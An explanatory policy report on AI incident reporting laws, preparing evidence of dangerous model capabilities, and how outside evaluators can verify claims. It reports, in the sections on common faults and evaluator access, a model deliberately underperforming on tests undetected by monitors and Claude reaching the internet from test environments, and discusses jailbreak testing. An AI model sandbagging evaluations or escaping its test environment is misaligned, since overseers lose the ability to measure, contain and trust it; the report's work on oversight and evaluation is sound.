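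A year after the law passed, California was still working out how to implement it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, treats as open questions which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident reports. The report defends the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The conclusion about information is persuasive partly because the report supports the law. One of the writers has since joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so the group knew the system well but was not detached from it.

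### New York and Illinois

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. That is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the 72 hours start later if a developer is slow to decide whether something was an incident. The governor's office also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

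Illinois's counterpart is SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups it with the California and New York measures as part of an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS also notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Developers may therefore face several similar state duties for a while, or Congress may replace them all with one federal rule.

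The table compares the EU and Californian duties.

| Duty | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Power to act | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Model meets the threshold, or the provider learns that it will | Two weeks | Commission | Designation and fines | Public list of models, with trade secrets protected |
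| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code's deadlines | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Document requests, evaluation, restriction, recall and fines | Article 78 |
| Code of Practice model report | Signatories | Launch on the EU market | By launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Same as for incidents | Article 78 |
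| SB 53 incident report | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | OES; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Civil penalties | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share it |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | OES | Civil penalties | Confidential |

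### A dangerous result in the laboratory

Suppose a developer's team finds, two weeks before launch, that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The model did not escape its test environment or deceive anyone, and nobody has been harmed.

In the EU, the developer should already have notified the Commission that the model exists, but it has no serious incident to report. If the official Punto Informatico quotes speaks for the Commission, the AI Office would not apply the Act to the test. A developer that has signed the Code must describe its evaluations in the model report, but that report is due at launch, and the full version may come three weeks later. The AI Office could therefore receive the details five weeks after the test and three weeks after the model went on sale. If the developer kept the model for internal use, there might be no launch to trigger the report.

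In California, the result is not a critical safety incident. If the developer is large and already uses the model internally, the result may appear in the next summary to OES, up to three months later. If the model is still only being tested, the developer could argue that there is no internal use to assess. SB 53 also requires a public report on catastrophic-risk assessments when a new model comes out, but OES learns nothing from it before the public does. A New York duty that begins with a safety incident would be no more help, and federal testing is voluntary.

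So none of these laws clearly requires a developer to hand over a laboratory result showing a dangerous capability when it finds one, even though such a result is among the easier claims for an oversight body to check. Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests of a model's behaviour can show that a capability is present. They argue that such tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides them well leaves the same record as one that never had any.

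Legislators could attach a reporting duty to the risk thresholds that developers already set. SB 53 makes large developers publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the Code requires signatories to define levels of systemic risk. A developer would send a short confidential notice within a few days of a model reaching one of these thresholds, or of the developer becoming unable to rule that out, whether or not it plans a launch. There are good reasons not to require reports on every test. Researchers need to try things that fail, and reporting every troubling result would create more false alarms and more sensitive files that could be stolen. These objections are weaker when developers must report only the few results that reach their own thresholds.

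A developer might respond by setting its thresholds higher, so the recipient would need some power to challenge them. The AI Office is better placed to do this than OES because it can demand documents and test models. But the Court of Justice or an amendment would first have to settle whether the Act lets it use these powers before a model reaches the market.

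## Preparing the evidence file

An oversight body usually knows less about a model than the finder does, and it may have only a few days to decide. The file should let the body's staff repeat the test, or at least find the test's weak points, without having to trust the finder.

### An invented file

The table lists the eleven entries of an evidence file in order, filled in for an invented case in which a security firm has tested the unreleased Model N and compared it with Model P, an older model the public can already use.

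| Entry | What the firm writes (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Without its safeguards, Model N can break into simulated company servers with no human help |
| Model version and safeguards | Build of 2 March, tested once with the release safeguards and once without any |
| Threat scenario | A criminal with basic programming skills attacks small firms that patch their software late |
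| Tasks and scoring | 40 attack tasks; the model succeeds if it retrieves a secret file, and a script checks this |
| Elicitation | Two engineers for three weeks, standard hacking tools, the same budget for every attempt, no jailbreaks |
| Runs and results | One attempt per task: 12 of 40 without safeguards, 1 of 40 with them; logs of every attempt, including failures |
| Comparator | Model P, same tasks and tools: 10 of 40 |
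| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for 12 of 40: about 17% to 47% |
| Assumptions | The servers resemble real ones; Model N did not see the solutions in training |
| Known objections | No security team watched the servers; the gap between 12 and 10 may be chance |
| Action and urgency | Please rerun the tasks within ten days, as the launch is three weeks away; we do not ask for a restriction yet |

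The claim comes first because it determines what evidence the file needs. It has to describe behavior a tester can check, such as Model N breaking into a server, because nobody can check "Model N is dangerous".

The file needs more than a product name to identify the model version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), "GPT-5.6 Sol" in August 2026 meant a new model in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI distinguished them by month of release. A finder who wrote only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could have led the oversight body to test the wrong model.

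Finders should include the objections in the file, because they know the weak points of their own test best and the developer will raise them anyway. The request should also fit the evidence. The firm asks only for a second test because its numbers don't justify a stronger request.

### Which claims the numbers support

The logs show Model N getting into the servers in 12 tasks. This supports the claim that it has the capability, even though it failed at 28 other tasks.

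These results give much less support to the claim that Model N adds to what criminals can already do. Two equally able models, each with a 27.5% chance of success on every task, would differ by two or more successes about 70% of the time. On the severity scale that Anthropic drafted after the Fable 5 dispute, the capability gain would be close to zero.

The totals could still leave out something important. Suppose Model N solved all ten tasks that Model P solved, and two more that no public model has ever solved. Those two might matter most. The firm should therefore list the results task by task, so that testers can start with the ones only Model N solved.

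The firm also left out of the comparator entry whether it tested Model P with safeguards on. If it did, ordinary users can already get help with ten of the tasks from Model P, and would get help with only one from Model N as released. If it tested Model P without safeguards, 12 against 10 is a fair comparison of the two models' abilities, but it doesn't show how much help the public gets from Model P today.

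It is harder to say whether the safeguards fail. They cut the successes from 12 to 1, so they stopped most ordinary attempts. The engineers may be able to tell from the log of the remaining success whether the model recognised an attack and helped anyway or mistook the task for routine maintenance. But they tried no jailbreaks, so they learned little about what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test that counts a defence as successful only if it holds through every attempt the attacker makes. That rule is sensible because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker making 40 attempts would get through at least once about 64% of the time.

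The numbers don't support the claim that harm is likely, because they don't measure who will have access to Model N, how well real firms defend themselves or what criminals would gain. The best evidence of how likely harm is might be what criminals have already done with Model P. The firm could not know this, but a national cyber agency might.

### Results with and without safeguards

An official who saw only the 12 of 40 result might think the company was about to sell a working tool for break-ins. The 1 of 40 result alone would not show what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a good jailbreak.

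Bowen and colleagues made this argument in 2025 with the comparison described earlier, in which GPT-4o scored about as well as o1 on hazardous chemistry but refused far less often. They also tested two other models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Refusals alone did not distinguish o1 from Gemini, which answered only about 45% of the chemistry questions correctly. Both results were needed to single out GPT-4o, the only one of the four models to exceed the researchers' limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance. They chose those limits arbitrarily to show how the method works.

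When *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) appeared, few companies published safety results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1, but Anthropic reported only on versions of its models that rarely refused, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. The paper therefore proposed requiring companies to disclose both results to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public disclosure. Sharing more with government than with the public suits an evidence file, since the result without safeguards is often the more sensitive one.

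Practice has improved since. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The version without refusal training fell well short of running one by itself, and the fully trained version refused. A reader can tell from these two results that Anthropic was not relying on refusals alone.

Outside finders often can't get a version of the model without safeguards. If they use milder questions instead, as Bowen and colleagues did, they should say so in the file and not present the result as the model's full ability.

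### The STREAM standard

Finders with evidence about a model's chemical or biological weapons capabilities can use *STREAM (ChemBio)* as a checklist. It lists 28 items that a developer should include when it publishes the results of tests for these capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and non-profits. STREAM covers *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but doesn't fully cover *uplift studies*, which measure how much better people do with a model's help.

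To show how the test relates to a danger, the developer describes the capability and the threat, including the type of attacker and the step at which the model would help. The developer also states what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose that score in advance. It includes a sample question and answer so that outsiders can judge how hard and relevant the test is.

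Nine items concern how the developer built and scored the test, though some apply only to certain tests. The developer always reports the number of questions, the answer format (with any change to the designers' scoring), and who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. The format matters because a model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list without being able to produce it. If people grade written answers, the developer reports their qualifications, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model grades them, the developer names it, describes its instructions and reports whether anyone compared its grades with those of other graders. These details matter partly because AI graders have given higher marks to models from their own family.

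To document elicitation, the developer identifies the exact version it tested, lists the active safeguards and any attempts to get around them, and describes the prompts, tools, extra training and computing limits. McCaslin and colleagues would ideally like tests both with and without safeguards. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1 that they mention, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Training a model to stop refusing may also make it less capable, so the result without safeguards may not be the maximum.

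The developer summarizes the results, usually with the average and the best score. The best score is included because a single dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker. The developer also gives the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and reports results under other conditions, such as when the model has more tools. This makes it harder to publish only the most convenient results.

Five items cover comparisons with the model's performance. If people took the same test, the developer reports their number, expertise and scores, how it recruited them, the time, tools and incentives they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Tired or badly paid experts would do worse, making the model look more dangerous than it is. If nobody took the test, the developer explains why and offers another comparison.

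The last five items concern the conclusion. The developer states what it concluded and which evidence counted most, what results would have changed its mind, and how it expects performance to improve over the next three to six months. For an open-weight model, the forecast should cover the next 12 to 24 months. The developer also reports how long its staff had to consider the results before release and any serious disagreements among them.

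Each STREAM item earns one point if the report contains all or most of the information, half a point if it contains a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly check a test unless the report earns the full point on every item. A developer could earn a perfect score by honestly describing a bad test, so the score doesn't show that the test was good or that the model is safe. STREAM is meant for published reports, so it has no item for what action the finder wants or when it is needed. Its designers think extending it to cyber tests would be fairly simple.

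### How developers' reports compare with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out before the standard did. For each company's best-reported test, OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19.

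A report can be good by industry standards and still leave out much of what a checker needs. These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited the Claude report with a "high level of detail". But none of them contained a sample question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of which results would have changed the conclusion.

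All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. But they showed their assessments to the companies before finishing, and many of the omissions they found, such as the lack of a sample question, are easy to confirm.

No public STREAM grades seem to exist for reports from 2026, so it is hard to say how much reporting has improved. Some individual practices match the standard. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for some jailbreak tests and includes a dated list of changes, which notes a set of health results that OpenAI corrected after finding a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identifies which of the two models was tested in each section, and normally reports results for the final version.

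Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having "no safeguards". The difference matters to anyone estimating what the model could do with every protection removed. In an evidence file, "no safeguards" should come with a list of what the testers switched off.

Practice may be moving away from STREAM on the use of test scores. hugobowne, in *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's risk evaluations, reports that the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on scores that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the company's tests of how well models work autonomously no longer separate strong models from weaker ones, leaving it "going on vibes". An overall judgement may be the best anyone can do once a model passes every test, but an oversight body can't check a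 judgement by rerunning it. The body would need the reasons in writing, and preferably a harder test.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list and justify three assumptions when they call a model safe: that they have thought of every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real ones, and that the testers brought out everything the model can do. If a developer can't justify these, Barnett and Thiergart argue, nobody should conclude anything about the model beyond the specific tests. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, whose methods experts can study. Justifying them is harder for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would consider.

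A finder who claims that a model is dangerous, rather than safe, must assume that a model that succeeds in the test would also succeed outside it. The finder doesn't need to have thought of every threat, because one is enough. Weak elicitation isn't a problem either, because better elicitation could only add successes.

The firm testing Model N assumes that the simulated servers resemble real ones, that the engineers gave the model no help a criminal would lack, and that the model worked out the attacks rather than remembering them from its training data. The firm can check the last assumption by writing five new tasks and comparing the model's success rate on them with its rate on the original tasks. In the file, the firm should state how it checked each assumption and what would follow if it were wrong. For example, if most small firms run monitoring software that the simulation lacked,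 the 12 successes would make Model N seem more dangerous than it is.

When a developer answers a submission with reassuring test results, the oversight body should ask the developer, as well as the submitter, to list what it tried. Otherwise the developer could rebut well-documented evidence of a capability with tests that missed it only because they involved too little effort.

### Common faults

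Selected transcripts can mislead people even when they are genuine. A reader shown a log of a model breaking into a server may never ask about the 28 times it failed. Random sampling helps prevent this. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of using another Claude model to check a random 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs that the tested model had refused or held back. A finder could include a random sample alongside the most alarming logs, or let the oversight body choose which ones to read.

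Reading logs won't catch everything, though. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without its monitors detecting it, at least when researchers told it to. A low score can therefore be misleading even if the model appears to be trying in the transcripts.

Leaving out relevant comparisons can hide a danger as easily as exaggerate one. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved a little. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the others. They disclosed that this comparison was also flawed, because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

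The choice of scoring can have the same effect. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's designers later required the models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%, an improvement that did not show up on the easier version. The designers published their preferred method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have known it. But a finder who changes a standard test should explain why and, if possible, run both versions.

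Elicitation is inadequate when testers give up early or use worse tools than a real attacker would. When the evidence is meant to show that a model is dangerous, the problem is usually inadequate elicitation of the model it is compared with. If the engineers spent three weeks on Model N and an afternoon on Model P, the gap between their scores of 12 and 10 may only reflect the extra effort.

A finder can also choose the threshold after seeing the result. Someone who has seen 12 successes can easily decide that the threshold was always ten. To prevent this, the finder can *pre-register* the threshold by giving it to someone credible before the test. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of science graduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has them, so more tests are needed.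 The firm could have sent the oversight body a similar rule before it started testing.

Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on its ability to run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that the company associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but a reader will trust such reasons more if the company wrote them down before it knew the score.

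### Handling hazardous details

The file must contain the dangerous details so that others can check the claim. The finder can include them by dividing the file into three parts for different readers.

The first part is a two- or three-page summary for officials. It contains the claim, the main results, the comparator, the strongest objections and the requested action, but no prompts or attack steps. The comparator and objections must be included because a minister may read nothing else. For Model N, a summary that reported the 12 successes but omitted Model P's 10 would be accurate but badly misleading.

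The second part is a technical annex for testers whom the oversight body has cleared for the subject. It contains the tasks, scoring rules, software settings and enough detail about the elicitation to repeat the test. Testers may not need every detail at first. For example, McCaslin and colleagues print a sample question about modifying a pathogen with the pathogen's name and the key steps blacked out. A reader can still see that the question requires a full laboratory protocol and is about as difficult as the average question in the test.

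The raw logs, working prompts and any jailbreak form the third part, which the finder should not email or attach to the annex. A custodian, either at the oversight body or at an organisation that both sides accept, keeps them and shows them to named people on secure equipment. The custodian records who saw which files, when and why, and whether anyone made a copy. If a technique later leaks, this record narrows the search for the source. The finder should also compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and put it in the annex. A tester can then confirm later that the logs are the ones the finder submitted.

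Sometimes even cleared testers at the oversight body can't see everything, perhaps because the material is classified in another country. STREAM lets a developer withhold hazardous details from its public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government testing institute, which then confirms in the report what it has seen. The same arrangement would work for the finder's file, and the third party's statement should name the documents and the questions it checked. A statement like "we reran 10 of the 40 tasks and the model solved the same three" would add evidence, not just another opinion like "we reviewed the evidence and share the concern."

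## Checking evidence the developer will not release

An outsider can vouch for evidence only after seeing it, and the developer often refuses to show it. The developer may hold the only copy of the model without its safeguards, or the only records of how the model was trained, and may have good reasons not to release them. An oversight body can still check a claim without taking possession of the evidence, but it must take something on trust whichever method it uses.

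### What the secrecy protects

The most valuable secret is usually the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. Developers guard the weights mainly against thieves, but they also hide training methods and unreleased products from competitors, and hazardous results from the public. A developer may also want to keep an attack method from the state's intelligence agencies. The oversight body has to keep its test questions secret from the developer.

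Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Malicious actors could use some of the information, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. These are good reasons to withhold it from the public, but weak ones to withhold it from an official with a security clearance and a legal duty of confidentiality. An oversight body should therefore ask the developer what the secret is and who must not learn it. If the developer is concerned about competitors, the body's staff can examine the evidence under a confidentiality agreement. If it is concerned about another government agency, such as the NSA, the staff also need a rule against sharing the evidence with other agencies.

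Producing a version that everyone can read is harder, because removing trade secrets can also remove the evidence. A person who knew about past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

### From reading a report to working inside the company

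The table lists six ways of checking, from least to most access.

| Way of checking | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the reported results | Whether the results are accurate and complete |
| Watching the developer's test | That the developer ran the test as described that day | Which model was answering, and how many earlier runs the developer discarded |
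| Querying the model | How the model handles the checker's own tasks | What it could do without refusals and filters |
| Testing without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How easily someone could get past them |
| Inspecting internals and records | Signs that the model held back, and how the developer got its results | Anything missing from the records |
| Working inside the company | How staff use the model and what worries them | Anything the company keeps from the evaluator |

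A careful reader can expose a bad argument without access to the model. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

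But a reader of the public version may not know how uncertain the company was. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public sentence was a fair summary of the central estimate, but an official deciding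 whether to act would have needed to know about the uncertainty.

Watching a test is more useful if the observer has some control over it. An observer who brings five new tasks on the day can be fairly sure that the developer hasn't rehearsed them. The observer should also ask how the company uses the model, because a test of the public version may not apply to the version that staff use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that developers' published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where they had used their models. Chan was drawing on this summer's break-ins, in which models ran without some of the usual safeguards.

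Even competitors can arrange tests with fewer safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests (PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Testing a more capable model this way is riskier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three break-ins that the company found among its own test runs. In each, Claude had reached the internet from a third party's test environment or while interacting with one. An oversight body should therefore show that it can contain a model before it asks for one without safeguards.

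For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR test internal models and read their *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to METR, as quoted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR might include in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the public report itself.

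### Access, information and time

An evaluator with full access to a model will still miss things if it has only three days and no documentation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

They divide access to the model into three kinds. With *black-box* access, evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. The developer can still switch off the filters or supply a version that doesn't refuse.

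*Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as *log-probabilities*, which record how likely each possible next piece of text was. Suppose a model never gives a dangerous answer in ten attempts, but its log-probabilities show that it had a 5% chance of giving one each time. An attacker who asked 60 times would have about a 95% chance of getting it.

*White-box* access is full access to a model, including the ability to train it further. Evaluators could use this access to find out how little extra training it takes to remove the model's refusals.

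Useful information for evaluators includes the training data, the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards. The time they have to test a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. In 2025, UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and information reduce both false positives and false negatives, because evaluators can fix faulty tests and repeat surprising results.

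They combine the three into access levels, and recommend when to use each:

| Level | Access and information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

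The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. The AI Office doesn't have to accept this interpretation.

Choosing a level of access by the size of the jump is difficult in practice, because nobody knows how big the jump is until someone has tested the model. An oversight body could start with black-box access and require more if the first results were alarming. The access it needs also depends on the claim it is checking. Black-box access may be enough to confirm that a model can break into a server, but confirming a developer's assurance that it can't takes much deeper access and more time.

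Deeper access also exposes more secrets. Evaluators can sometimes use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest a controlled connection that never hands over the weights, accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. They think such measures can probably contain the risks, as similar measures do in other industries.

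They also suggest that the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weaker, because companies volunteer access that burdens them little, which is little evidence about the access they refuse.

### A secret test of a secret model

Suppose an oversight body wants to test Model N, the invented model from the evidence file, on 200 unpublished questions about making biological weapons. The developer won't let the model's weights out of its control, and the body won't show the developer the questions. Both can keep their secrets if the test runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a computer chip meant to keep even the computer's owner from reading its contents.

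*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. The feature could let the two sides run only code that both had approved, without either seeing the other's data. The evaluation would have five steps.

The developer and the oversight body each commit to a file by exchanging hashes. The developer's file contains the model weights, and the body's contains its questions, answer key and scoring rules. Each side adds a long random number to its file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents by hashing the guess. Neither side can reconstruct the other's file from its hash, or later substitute a different file without changing the hash.

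The hash fixes which file the test will use, but the body still has to trust that the file is Model N. A developer could hash a weaker model instead. To catch this, someone has to take another hash from the servers that run the finished product and compare the two hashes.

**Load.** Engineers from both sides read and approve the test program, and an operator loads it into the sealed area. Before anyone sends a secret, the chip produces an *attestation*, a statement that contains the program's hash and is signed with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks that the hash matches the program it approved, then sends its encrypted file along with a key that only the sealed program can use.

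Both sides now depend on the chip's manufacturer, and on their own engineers to have noticed any code that would leak a secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. A developer that owns the computer also has the best opportunity to tamper with it, so it would be better to run the test in a data centre that both sides trust.

During the run, the program checks both files against their hashes, gives the model the questions and scores its answers. It also keeps a *signed log*, in which every entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If anyone removes or changes an entry, the later hashes no longer match.

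The log covers only the runs in the sealed area. A developer that disliked a result could restart the computer and try again. The body can prevent this by sending a fresh key for each run and counting the keys. That requires its staff to be online during the test, which Charnock and colleagues list as a practical drawback of such environments. The body must also trust the quality of the test, because the chip does not correct weak elicitation.

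The chip attests to the result by signing a final statement that contains it and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer, even without seeing any of the files. They have to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, because anyone who had it could sign a false result.

The program might release only the agreed result, such as the total score, and then delete everything else. If it released a score for every question, the developer might work out parts of the answer key after enough repeated tests. But the body can't tell from the total alone whether Model N lacked the knowledge or a software fault cut its answers short. A sensible compromise would be to leave the encrypted answers with a custodian, who lets one cleared person read a random sample. Everyone else would then have to trust the custodian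 and that reader.

Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of these techniques to be available soon. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such privacy-preserving tools would probably need to become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone could rely on them at scale. The method looks manageable for a set of short questions. A hacking test is harder to run this way because the model needs a whole simulated network to attack, which must also be inside the protected system.

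### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement would be "the model with this hash gave this answer to this question." The prover commits to the weights, then turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step is correct. The checker tests the equations at random points that the prover could not predict. A false calculation would almost certainly fail, and the checker learns nothing about the weights. The parties then rely on mathematics and correct software, and no longer have to trust a chip manufacturer.

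These proofs were long far too slow for large models. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic announced a faster prototype, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Anthropic and its university and industry collaborators tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives these measurements:

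- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100, a common type of AI chip, can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds.
- Producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic figures cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its reported speed.

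For the 200 questions, this would be practical. If each question and answer came to 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce all the proofs in about half an hour, and the body could check them in about an hour. For UK AISI's hacking tests, which used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, proving one attempt would take ten and a half days on one chip, and checking it would take 19 days. More computers would shorten that, but FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time, and a model breaking into a network has to keep track of far more.

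FlashProve's proofs also apply to a model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas providers generally use decimal arithmetic and some randomness. An honest provider's ordinary answers may therefore fail the check. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers produced in the ordinary way matched the provable model's top choice at every position. A looser check would accept such answers but give a weaker guarantee. Infobae adds that the method hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and that someone might learn about the weights from how long a proof takes.

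An evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that customers are getting the model it tested, but only if the developer attaches proofs to its public answers. Anthropic has not announced any plan to do that with Claude. A proof would identify only the model that wrote an answer, so the evaluator would still have to judge whether the answer was dangerous and whether the developer's filters would have blocked it.

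### What inspectors can add

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the technical methods they surveyed need years of development, but that people with enough access can often do the same work. For example, an inspector could stand in the data centre and watch a technician take the hash from the servers that run the product. The developer would then no longer choose which file is hashed, which is the biggest gap in the sealed test. They also think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. An engineer may know that the company ran a test four times and reported only one result, which a hash of that result would not reveal.

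Inspectors must understand what they are looking at, though, and the company must give them access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders do something similar.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer, with some of the access its employees have. On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised such access at Anthropic and wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

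Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October, according to sources cited in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, although Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

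On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR may publicly criticise those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Only METR has this level of access. Biological weapons are among the dangers an oversight body would most want assessed independently, but the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, where evaluators do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

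Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The comparison is useful, but METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot give orders to the company it examines and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

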